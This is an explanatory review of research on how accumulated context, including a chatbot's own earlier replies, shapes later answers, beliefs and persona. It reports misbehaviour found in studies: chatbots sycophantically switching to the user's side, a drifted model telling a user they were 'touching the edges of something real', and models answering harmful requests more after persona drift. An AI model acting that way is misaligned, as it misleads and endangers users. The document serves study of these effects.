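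In a subset of 264 conversations, replacing the chatbot's replies with short text raised the final score by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1, and replacing them with long text raised it by 0.068. If total length or the chatbot's share of the text caused the harm, the short replacements should have helped noticeably more. They did not, so the improvement must have come from removing what the replies said. This is the best evidence so far that content matters more than quantity, at least in conversations of this kind. These conversations are short, though, and quantity might matter only after hundreds of replies.

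The average gain was also small, at 0.027 across all 2,973 conversations that Li and colleagues could replay with the short neutral replies. About a third of the sharded conversations in the study had gone clearly worse than the single-message version, so the neutral replies must have either improved few of them or made nearly as many others worse. Replacing a model's earlier replies can make a conversation worse because the model sometimes needs them.

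To find out which replies did the damage, Li and colleagues selected 237 conversations that had gone badly and neutralized one reply at a time, letting the model rewrite everything after it. In 63.7 percent of these conversations, at least one such edit improved the result, although most individual edits changed nothing. This figure probably overstates the effect, because the conversations were chosen for having failed and each got about six new chances, so some would have improved by luck. A check with Qwen3-14B, in which the model replayed some conversations without any edit, confirmed that the edits had an effect beyond luck. The pattern suggests that a few replies send a conversation wrong and that most of the chatbot's text is harmless.

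### Context pollution in everyday conversations

People rarely give facts one at a time, as the simulated user does in a sharded task, so Jenny Huang and colleagues used real conversations from the public collections WildChat and ShareLM in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*. Four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, wrote the next reply from different versions of the conversation history. GPT-5 then compared each reply with the one the same model had written from the full history.

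| What the model saw besides the current message | Quality compared with full history |
|---|---|
| The user's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | Often as good or better |
| Only the most recent exchange | Often as good |
| The user's messages, with a placeholder for each reply | Slightly worse |
| Nothing | Much worse |

The first two versions used about an eighth as much text as the full history. They worked so well partly because 36.4 percent of the users' later messages made sense on their own. The models also tended to rehash their earlier replies when the context included them in full. With summaries, their new replies were about a quarter shorter and kept closer to the question.

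The one-sentence summaries shorten the chatbot's replies while mostly keeping their message. They often did slightly better than the full text, which could mean that the amount of chatbot text does some harm. But the summaries also leave out faulty code, invented details and habits of phrasing, so they change the content as well as the length.

The "own words" in the main comparison were also mostly another model's, because the histories contained the original chatbot's replies. When Huang and colleagues had each model continue from its own replies, leaving those replies out often made no difference to quality. The slight loss from using placeholders may therefore not apply to a chatbot reading its own text.

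Huang and colleagues use the term context pollution for errors, fabrications and stylistic habits that pass from a model's earlier replies into later ones. In one example, a user asked for code that uses UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later asked for another method, t-SNE, instead. The model carried over a UMAP setting, which caused a bug. When the researchers removed the earlier reply, the model wrote correct code.

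To find out how often a chatbot's earlier replies lead it into errors, researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 examine 729 replies that GPT-5.2 had written in 150 conversations. It flagged 104 of them, or 14.3 percent, spread across 39 percent of the conversations. In the most common type, GPT-5.2 stuck to the plan of an earlier reply although the user had asked for something else (39 cases). It also reused incorrect code (30 cases) and repeated a false fact (27 cases).

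The researchers then tested whether long context alone explained these 96 cases. They replaced every earlier reply with unrelated text of the same length, either Wikipedia passages or random computer code, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. Claude Haiku 4.5 detected no pollution in the new replies.

That rules out bare length as the cause of the pollution, but the perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears. Pollution means something has carried over from an earlier reply, and filler contains nothing relevant to carry over. Some of the 96 cases might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had tried again with the original history. The filler was also strange enough for the model to detect, and one reply included an apology that its earlier replies had been "unrelated garbage text".

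The test's main limitation is that it compares all of the content with none of it, so it can't show whether ten polluted replies are worse than one.

### Errors that lead to more errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) varied how many errors a conversation contained while holding its length constant. They gave each model a list pairing five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn, the user named a word, and the model added its number to a running total and stated the new total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but their accuracy declined as the conversation went on.

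To find out why, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen fraction was wrong, kept the history the same length, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was still lower than at the start, which is length degradation. Accuracy fell further as the fraction of wrong answers rose, which is self-conditioning. The researchers checked only whether the model had added the right number to the previous total, so an earlier wrong total didn't automatically make the next answer count as wrong.

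Larger models solved the problem of length but not the problem of earlier errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they got worse as the researchers added errors to it.

Self-conditioning also doesn't require a chatbot that writes far more than its user. In this task the user supplies a word and the model supplies a number. Both write about equally little, yet the model's earlier errors still made its later answers less accurate.

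The effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before answering. They were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues read the reasoning and found that the models did not refer back to their earlier totals. The service had also removed the reasoning from previous turns, so there was less old text to influence the models.

Laban and colleagues, by contrast, found that reasoning didn't help. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 kept 64 and 61 percent of their single-message scores in sharded conversations, and the average for all 15 models was 61. The difference is probably due to the tasks. In the running sum, the user's messages contain everything the model needs for the next answer, so it never has to guess. In a sharded task, the first message is incomplete, and a model that answers anyway has to make up the missing details.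 Reasoning models may make up more, since their replies were about a third longer than those of the other models.

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two failed solutions and told them to check each one before writing their own, so the models couldn't simply ignore the mistakes. Scores typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points across eight kinds of problem. The table averages the results for five of the models over four sets of competition math problems.

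| Model | No failed solution (% correct) | One failed solution | Two failed solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96 | 94 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 83 | 83 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61 | 47 | 45 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52 | 36 | 36 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51 | 18 | 21 |

Qwen3-32B lost 16 points here, although reasoning had protected models of the same family in the running-sum task. Reasoning seems to help when a model can work out the answer from scratch, and less when it has to engage with the earlier attempt. The strongest models lost only 2 or 3 points, which is encouraging, but when a model makes few errors, a drop that small can mean a large relative increase in errors. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate rose from about 4 to 6 percent.

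Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. In a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24, even after this warning, a model's new solution was closer in structure to the failed one than the solutions it wrote without seeing the failed one. A user who tells a chatbot "that's wrong, try again" may therefore still get a variation on the same mistake.

The failed solutions in the main experiment came from the three open models that had done best on each kind of problem. Most of the 11 models were therefore given other models' mistakes, so the results mainly concern bad content from any source. But Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revise its own answers, and its accuracy gradually declined. Its accuracy rose when it instead solved each problem many times from scratch and took the most common answer.

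### The user's mistakes and the chatbot's

A false statement might do more harm when it comes from the user, because the model may defer to it, or when it appears in the chatbot's turn, because the model treats it as its own. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) compared the two cases with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one version, the user asks for a solution and suggests a wrong one. In the other, the wrong solution appears as the chatbot's earlier reply, and the user repeats the request without objecting. The researchers also tested opinions on controversial claims, such as that employers should be allowed to monitor their staff. They first found which side each model usually took, then put the opposite view into the context.

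| Measure | Error or opposite view from the user | Error or opposite view in the chatbot's earlier turns |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in coding success | 45% | 36% |
| Drop in accuracy on geometry problems | 39% | 37% |
| Answers that switched sides on a controversial claim | 18% | 28% |

Without any such context, fewer than 5 percent of the answers on controversial claims departed from the model's usual side.

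In the coding test, one wrong suggestion from the user did more damage than a chatbot mistake that appeared in five earlier turns. This is consistent with Bogdan and Lindsey's finding that characters described by the user persisted slightly more strongly, although the gap here is wider. On controversial claims, however, the chatbot's supposed earlier opinion had more effect than the user's. This may be because an opinion can't be checked the way a calculation can, so the chatbot relies mainly on consistency.

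Smaller models differ in whether the user's words or the chatbot's own words influence them more. Nam and colleagues gave seven of them hard multiple-choice questions, with a wrong option already in the context, and measured how often a model's wrong answers matched that option. Each question had three wrong options, so wrong answers picked at random would match about 33 percent of the time. Gemma 2 2B's wrong answers matched 35 percent of the time when the option came from the user, 45 percent when it had appeared in two of the chatbot's turns, and 94 percent when it had appeared in five. Qwen2.5-3B followed the user much more readily, matching 89 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent after two chatbot turns and 65 percent after five.

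In these tests the researchers picked the wrong option at random, so it was often not a mistake the model would have made by itself, but the model still followed it. For this effect, a chatbot's "own words" are whatever text appears in its turns, and it makes little difference whether the chatbot wrote them.

The same study has some of the clearest evidence that repetition matters. Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, the accuracy of three small models fell by 10 to 42 percent after one mistaken reply, depending on the model, and by 24 to 62 percent after five. Each extra reply added only a short wrong answer, so length is an unlikely cause. The user's request also appeared again before every repetition, so the number of mistakes grew much faster than the chatbot's share of the text.

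## Do a chatbot's stated beliefs drift?

A change in a chatbot's opinion on gun control is hard to detect, and it isn't clear that a language model has beliefs at all. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore define belief by what a model does. A stated belief is the distribution of answers the model gives to a question. If it supports a plastics ban in 80 of 100 attempts, its stated belief is 80 percent support. They also measure behavior, which is the distribution of the model's choices among actions, such as booking a vegan restaurant or a different one. A belief shift is a change in either distribution after text has accumulated in the context.

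This definition covers what a model answers but not how firmly it holds that answer. An ideal observer who starts with no opinion about a coin and sees k heads in n tosses expects heads next with probability (k + 1) / (n + 2). The estimate is 50 percent after one head in two tosses and also after twenty heads in forty. One more head raises it to 60 percent in the first case but only to 51 percent in the second.

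Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, found that language models are inconsistent in how firmly they hold a belief. They gave nine models the results of 64 coin tosses, either as a full list or as a count of heads and tails, and then added new tosses. In either form, the old evidence should have carried as much weight as 64 new tosses. Depending on the model, it carried as much weight as 20 to 53 new tosses when given as a list, and 9 to 151 when given as a count. A before-and-after comparison can therefore miss a belief that has become much easier to change but hasn't changed yet.

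### Debating, persuading, reading and researching

Geng and colleagues asked each model a set of questions, had it carry out an activity that filled its context, and asked the questions again. They used four activities:

- **Debate:** two models from different developers argue opposite sides.
- **Persuasion:** one model spends up to ten rounds trying to change the other's position, using a set technique such as relevant facts or appeals to empathy.
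- **Reading:** the model reads political writings of up to 80,000 words.
- **Research:** the model searches for material on a topic and takes notes.

The debates and persuasion sessions covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one model would answer and another would refuse. The reading and research tasks covered 51 survey questions on subjects such as abortion and gun control. The table shows the percentage of stated positions that changed, then the percentage of actions that changed. The persuasion column covers only the technique of supplying facts.

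| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
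| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

GPT-5 changed 72.7 percent of its positions under the most effective technique and 61 to 66 percent under the other four. On a 0-to-100 agreement scale, its ratings moved an average of 29 points away from its original side after a debate, so the changes were not all tiny moves across the midpoint.

Still, the debate and persuasion figures probably overstate how easily a chatbot's views change, because the researchers chose questions on which models tend to disagree. Claude Sonnet 4 looks steadier partly because it often refused the unsafe requests, and its refusals tended to persuade the other model. Its actions changed about as often as GPT-5's.

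Reading tended to move stated positions toward the politics of the text, and the shifts were larger after conservative writings. Geng and colleagues think this is because most models started with a progressive leaning and so had more room to move in the other direction. Research had less effect, probably because the research program kept only short excerpts and summaries in the context.

### More text or new arguments?

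Geng and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 over two to ten rounds of persuasion. The models' stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds. This suggests that accumulated text isn't enough to move a belief, because if it were, the shift should grow with every round. The models' behavior kept changing up to the tenth round, so a user who occasionally asks the chatbot for its opinion might conclude that it has settled while its actions are still changing.

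The effect of reading length depended on the text. With two conservative books, increasing the reading from 5,000 to 20,000 and then 80,000 tokens generally produced larger shifts. With two progressive books, a belief either changed within the first few thousand tokens or hardly changed at all. Four books are too few to explain the difference, but the results for the progressive ones show that a sixteenfold increase in text can have almost no effect.

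Geng and colleagues also removed up to 200 sentences most relevant to each survey question. In the small set of conservative texts used for this test, Grok 4 changed 90 percent of its answers with the full texts and 83 to 90 percent without those sentences. They conclude that a text's general framing matters more than its specific facts. But the relevant sentences alone changed 77 to 90 percent of the answers, so either part of these texts had nearly as much effect as the whole.

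Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta asked nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for verdicts such as whether a text was toxic or written by AI. They picked cases where the models were likely to be unsure. Trivial changes, such as repeating the request or adding random characters, altered only 2 to 9 percent of verdicts, so random variation does not explain most of the verdict changes under pressure.

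Chatbots kept about 80 percent of their verdicts after a mild challenge. When the same challenge was repeated for ten turns, almost no verdicts changed after the second turn. When another model wrote each challenge in response to the conversation so far, chatbots kept about 80 percent of their verdicts after the first turn but only about half after the tenth. Verdicts kept changing only in the conversations with new arguments, although both kinds grew longer. Where the correct verdict was known, the changes were mostly for the worse.

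*Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) tested repetition more directly by placing the same text in the context over and over. The probabilities of the model's possible answers changed at first and then leveled off. Making the same point fifty times may therefore affect a chatbot's later answers only slightly more than making it ten times.

### Most of the persuasive text came from someone else

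The experiments by Geng and colleagues show that accumulated text can change what a model says and does. They provide little evidence about the effect of the imbalance, because the text that changed the beliefs came mostly from another speaker or a document. In a debate each model presumably writes about half of the conversation, and while reading it writes almost nothing. Grok 4 changed 27.2 percent of its positions while writing almost none of the text, whereas ChatGPT wrote 92 percent of the Brooks conversation. A chatbot's beliefs can therefore drift even when it writes only a small share of the text.

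A user's arguments can also change a chatbot's position within a few turns. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user talk with 13 chatbots about 38 contested topics for five turns. When the user gave an opinion and pressed the chatbot for its own, the typical chatbot sided with whichever view the user held on 50 percent of topics. When the user argued a side without asking for the chatbot's opinion, it did so on 79 percent.

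In both studies, the model's own replies were in the context too, and they may have slowed or sped up the change. To find out, researchers need to vary only whether the model can see its earlier answer, or whose answer it appears to be.

### When a model can see its own answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, ran this kind of test on Google's Gemma 3 12B. They asked it which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then told it what another model had answered and how accurate that model was, and asked for a final answer. The researchers had made up the other model, so they could set its advice and accuracy as they liked. In some trials Gemma could see its own first answer, and in others they had replaced it with "xx".

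Gemma changed its answer 32.5 percent of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1 percent of the time when it was visible. With opposing advice, the rates were 85.0 percent when the answer was hidden and 39.2 percent when it was visible. With no advice, Gemma never changed a visible answer. Showing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information about the city.

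The effect depended on whether the answer was presented as Gemma's own. When the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model, Gemma changed it 33.2 percent of the time, about as often as when the answer was hidden (31.3 percent). On a trivial task, picking the even number out of two, the researchers replaced Gemma's correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma abandoned the wrong answer 74.5 percent of the time, so it wasn't simply copying. Seeing its own earlier answer therefore seems to discourage Gemma from changing it mainly when Gemma is unsure.

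Kumaran and colleagues also found that Gemma gave too much weight to advice that contradicted it. When its first answer was hidden, its confidence fell on average 2.6 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule. For example, if a model is 80 percent confident and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63 percent, and it should keep its answer. A drop 2.6 times as large would take its confidence to about 37 percent, and the model would switch. Advice that agreed with Gemma had close to the correct effect.

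When Gemma's first answer to a two-choice question was hidden and its confidence in that answer had been below about 77 percent, it usually switched to the answer of an adviser that was right only half the time. Such advice is no better than a coin toss, so Gemma should have ignored it.

GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview also stuck with answers they could see, and GPT-4o gave too much weight to opposing advice (the researchers couldn't measure this for o1-preview). GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model, shows a related bias. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) put the same answer in the chatbot's turn or the user's, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. GPT-5.2 was 8 to 22 percentage points more confident when the answer appeared as its own, depending on how they asked. The average for six other models was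 16 to 27 points, and the bias affected both right and wrong answers.

This resembles the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe, in which a model treats its own output as evidence about the world. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues similarly suggest that the model treats its answer as reliable because it would have written something else if it had been unsure. But a higher confidence rating may not mean that the model's estimate has changed. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that a model's stated confidence mostly reflects how ready it is to commit to an answer. The probabilities it assigns to the possible answers are a better guide to whether it is right.

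None of these effects requires the chatbot to write much. In the experiments with Gemma and GPT-5.2, the earlier answer could be a single letter.

### Do fifty earlier answers count for more than five?

The imbalance would matter more if a chatbot's earlier answers influenced it more strongly as they accumulated. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested this on 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models gave yes-or-no verdicts on computer code, forum comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier verdicts, 90 percent of which went the same way.

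The earlier verdicts shifted the probability of the next one by about 5 percentage points on average, and by roughly twice that when the model was initially unsure. Fifty earlier verdicts had no more effect than five. Five lopsided verdicts had the same effect wherever they appeared in a 50-turn conversation.

Temkit reports that the shift was toward the earlier verdicts, but by the formula printed in the paper, the negative average score would mean a shift away from them, so the direction is uncertain. The size is also uncertain because a program couldn't classify about 7 percent of the replies. Depending on what those replies meant, the true effect could be almost zero or nearly twice the reported size.

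This seems to conflict with Bigelow and colleagues' finding that inserted answers keep adding up until the model adopts a persona. Bigelow and colleagues inserted answers that only a particular character would give, whereas Temkit built the earlier verdicts from clear-cut cases, such as code with obvious security holes, which any competent reviewer would reject. This may explain the difference, because a run of such rejections is weak evidence that the reviewer is harsh. In the evidence formula, even fifty of them would add almost nothing. If this explanation is right, a long series of sensible replies should change a chatbot's beliefs very little, however much of the context it fills.

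The strong reaction to contradiction and the tendency to stick with a visible answer could also combine over a longer conversation. A user's objection might lead the chatbot to change its position, and each further reply in which the chatbot defends the new position might make the change harder to reverse.

This is only a hypothesis, because Kumaran and colleagues tested a single round of advice, and Geng and colleagues measured beliefs only immediately after each activity. To test it, researchers could persuade a model to change its position, stop the pressure, and then give it good evidence for its original view. If the model's own replies hold the new position in place, it should return to its original view more readily when those replies are hidden from it.

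## Does a chatbot's persona become unstable?

A chatbot's persona is the character it presents, including its tone, what it says it is, and how it treats the user. An operator may set part of the persona in the system prompt, for example by asking for a cheerful tutor. The rest is the default assistant character the developer trained into the model. Persona drift is a gradual move away from the prompted persona or the default one.

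*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* describes an early experiment that measured drift from a system prompt. Kenneth Li and colleagues had two copies of LLaMA-2-70B-chat talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as an instruction to answer only in French or to be joyful. At every round, the researchers replaced the partner's message with a test question and used a short program to score the answer, for instance by estimating the probability that it was in French. Across 200 conversations, the copy being tested gradually stopped following its instructions.

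It also began to follow its partner's instructions, which never appeared in its context, so it must have picked up the behavior from the partner's messages. The two copies presumably wrote similar amounts, so a chatbot can drift without writing more than its partner. If its own earlier replies had been the strongest influence, a French-speaking copy should have kept speaking French.

Their attention measurements also suggest that the instability comes from the partner's messages. In one attention head of the smaller LLaMA-2-7B, the system prompt's share of attention stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped after the partner's next message. This is only one head in an old model, but if the chatbot's own output were crowding out its instructions, we would expect the opposite pattern.

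### Finding the default persona inside a model

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how models drift from their default character. They worked with activations, the long lists of numbers that represent each token as a model processes it, from Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They told each model to play 275 characters, from a consultant and a reviewer to a ghost and a swarm. For every character, the model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, which gave 1,200 answers. Another model threw out answers that didn't fit the role. The researchers averaged the activations over the remaining answers, then did the same for the model's ordinary answers to the same questions. The Assistant Axis is the difference:

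axis = average for the default assistant − average over all the characters

Projecting a reply's activations onto this axis gives a number that is high when the model behaves like its usual self and low when it behaves like something else.

Moving a model's activations along the axis changed its behavior. When the researchers pushed them away from the assistant end, the model more often claimed to be someone else. Qwen, playing an economist, said it had been born in São Paulo. A stronger push made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose. Pushing toward the assistant end made all three models less likely to answer harmful requests that assigned them a role.

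Lu and colleagues then had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models under test had no system prompt. In conversations about coding and writing, the tested models moved slightly but stayed within their normal range. They moved much further from it when the user talked through emotional problems, as with a therapist, or discussed whether AI could be self-aware. This happened with all three tested models and all three simulated users.

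Drift on this scale can matter. In a separate test, the further a model's first reply was from the assistant end, the more likely the model was to answer a harmful question next (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52, depending on the model). The character also mattered, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers. In one simulated conversation about AI consciousness, the user said their family was worried. Qwen replied that the user was not losing touch with reality but "touching the edges of something real". It gave more measured answers when the researchers replayed the conversation while keeping its activations within their normal range.

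These were mid-sized open models without reasoning, and 15 turns is short compared with a conversation that lasts weeks. But the results show that a conversation's subject can matter a great deal even when the number of turns is the same.

### The latest message or the whole conversation?

To find out what moved the models, Lu and colleagues converted about 15,000 user messages into numerical summaries of their meaning and used these to predict the next reply's position on the axis. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation, an edit or practical instructions kept a model near its default. Four other kinds of message preceded drift:

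- pressing the model to reflect on its own workings
- asking it to describe what its experience is like
- asking for writing in a particular voice
- confiding something painful

The user's latest message alone explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the next reply's position. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends more on what the user has just said than on its previous position. If so, the chatbot's accumulated text would matter little, because a change of subject could undo its effect.

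But they didn't test the accumulated history as a competing predictor, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the latest message. A message about grief usually comes in a conversation that has been about grief for some time, so it also reflects the earlier messages. A proper comparison would put the same message after different histories.

The latest message explained only about 10 percent of the *change* from one reply to the next, but this doesn't show that the history matters. Even if the latest message fully determined a model's position, the change would also depend on the message before it. Since consecutive messages tend to be similar, most changes would be small and hard to predict.

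One of their case studies is more informative. The user's first message told Qwen to play a broker who deals in illegal stock tips, and Qwen immediately moved far from the assistant end. It moved further away when the user asked about the broker's background, then moved back when the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby investor should do research. After enough of these questions, Qwen returned to its normal range. It had complied with every earlier harmful request, but it refused the next one in half of the attempts.

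Ordinary questions brought Qwen back to its usual character, even though its replies as the broker were still in its context. Those replies may have slowed the return, since it took several questions. This is a single conversation, but it suggests that the user's messages can outweigh a run of replies in the wrong character.

### Coding sessions with thousands of steps

Coding agents are chatbots that can read files, run commands and edit programs. They are a useful test of the imbalance because the user may write one sentence and the agent often takes many steps in response.

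Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, collected 57 real sessions from 29 people who used Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. Most were software projects, though a few involved research or writing. The longest session they studied in detail had 1,242 turns and 9,643 agent steps, or about eight steps per turn.

To measure drift without disturbing a session, the researchers copied its text up to some point, added an unrelated question, and discarded the copy after the model answered. The main questions were personal questions about coding, such as the model's favorite programming language or whether it ever got tired of fixing bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 to 3. An answer like "I don't have personal preferences" scored 3, while one that simply chose Python and praised it scored 0.

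The researchers asked the same questions after meaningless filler with the same number of characters and the same pattern of turns as the real session. The drift gap is the average score after the filler minus the average score after the real text. Length and the chatbot's share of the text were the same in both versions, so neither can explain the gap by itself, and it has to come from the content.

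On the long session, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.3 points. The gap was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.38 for GPT-4o and 0.28 for GPT-5, and it was close to zero for Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. Claude had written the replies in this session, so the models from other companies were responding to another model's words.

Ding and colleagues also took closely spaced measurements near the start of the session:

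| Agent steps so far | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

For the three models that drifted, each figure is uncertain by about 0.4 either way, so most of the movement after step 25 could be chance. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single step, when the agent could have written at most one message. If the volume of the chatbot's text caused the drift, the gap should have started small and grown over the next thousand steps.

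The main tests in the later measurements gave the models a fixed window of about 30,000 characters, however long the session had run, so they could hardly show a gap that grew with total length. When the researchers repeated the test with the full text, the gap changed by only 0.01 between the beginning and the end. The margin of error was about 0.18, so a small increase is still possible. Across all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5's gap was slightly larger early than late, and it stayed about the same when the agent replaced older text with a summary.

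Text from an unrelated session produced about as much drift as the real session's text, and so did the real text in shuffled order. The drift therefore seems to come from the general character of agentic work, not from a particular sequence of replies building on one another.

Length could still play some part. In one comparison, answers scored 0.68 points lower after real text than in a fresh chat, but only 0.20 points lower than after filler. Filler alone therefore lowered scores by about 0.48 points, more than the 0.20 points added by the content. This may be an effect of length, but pages of nonsense are also unusual in a conversation and could change a model's manner for that reason.

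### How large is the drift?

The size of the drift is much less certain than its early start. Claude Sonnet 5's gap averaged 0.17 over the 57 sessions according to the main judge, but the averages from five judges of different model families ranged from −0.12 to 0.17. Their combined estimate was close to zero, at 0.04 on the 3-point scale.

The differences between models are more reliable. All five judges found more drift in Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 than in Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. In September 2026, Ding and colleagues added three newer models and found a gap of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6. So newer models aren't always steadier, but a model's persona can stay stable in a long agentic context.

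The changes were also fairly mild. The models still identified themselves as AI, and their answers to factual questions, such as the capital of France, hardly changed. They became more willing to express tastes and to talk about their relationship with the user. A programmer might not mind a coding agent saying it likes Python.

In a test that used no judge, the researchers asked for one command with no introduction or formatting, then counted the characters in the reply. In the long session, Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies were typically 7.5 times as long after the real text as after filler, and Haiku 4.5's were 2.3 times as long. Opus 4.1's were 7.9 times as long, although its answers to the personal questions had not drifted. A long session may increase the imbalance by making replies wordier. Newer models often kept to strict formats, so this may be less of a problem now.

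### Why did coding look stable in one study and not the other?

The two studies measured different things. Lu and colleagues looked at the model's internal state while it answered coding questions. Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask the model about itself, a question similar to the messages that Lu and colleagues found cause drift. The question alone can't explain the gap, since Ding and colleagues also asked it after the filler. But a coding session might leave a model stable while it codes and still change how it answers a question about itself.

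The two measures can also give conflicting results for the same model. Ding and colleagues took Qwen 3 32B after a coding session and pushed its activations back toward the assistant end of the axis. This restored its position on the axis, but its answers to the personal questions became slightly less assistant-like. The axis and the judge's score must therefore measure partly different aspects of persona.

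The two studies are evidence against the idea that volume alone causes drift. Coding replies are usually long, and an agent can work through many steps for every user message, so if volume were enough, coding should produce the most drift, and the drift should increase as the work goes on. In the first study, conversations about feelings and AI consciousness drifted far more than coding did. In the second, coding caused some drift, but it appeared early and then leveled off.

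This argument has two gaps. Neither study reports how many words each side wrote on each subject. Also, much of the text in an agent's context is program files and error messages, which perhaps neither the user nor the chatbot wrote during the session, so the chatbot's share of the context could be smaller than the number of steps suggests. Volume might also strengthen drift that something else has started. Shortening the replies in an emotional conversation while keeping their message would test the effect of volume, but neither study tried this.

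### When both speakers are chatbots

The imbalance is greatest when two copies of a model talk to each other, because no person writes anything after the opening. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that two copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk freely, tended to move from philosophy to expressions of gratitude, and then to short spiritual phrases and long rows of spiral emojis. The company called this a "spiritual bliss attractor state". An attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into from many starting points. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), more than 90 percent of these self-conversations reached this state.

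Opus 4 sometimes reached the same state when it had a task. In Anthropic's automated safety tests, another model played the user and often tried to provoke bad behavior. Opus 4 reached the state within 50 turns in about 13 percent of these conversations. One began with plans for a secret criminal network and ended with scattered Buddhist terms.

A feedback loop may be part of the explanation. As Ko and Geiping summarize it, Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025) proposes that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tendencies, so a small bias grows with every turn. This loop requires a partner with the same bias.

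The state that a conversation ends in depends heavily on the model. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarizes a later set of tests in which two copies of a Claude model talked for 30 turns, with 200 conversations per model:

| Model | Most common main topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | 50% |
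| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity | 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty | 50% |

*Section 7*, a companion summary, reports that 55 percent of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in coherent loops of talk about the conversation itself, without the collapse into emojis. In all these tests a model wrote everything after the opening, yet the results varied widely. Without human text, a model's tendencies may develop unchecked, but its training determines what they are.

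Ko and Geiping found the same kind of pattern in models from six companies. They had pairs of models discuss 20 controversial topics for 20 turns and converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning. When a model talked to a copy of itself, its replies began close to those of other models but ended in a separate region. This happened whether or not the researchers assigned opposing sides, and selected conversations ended in similar regions when rerun. Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did, which matches its main topic in the table.

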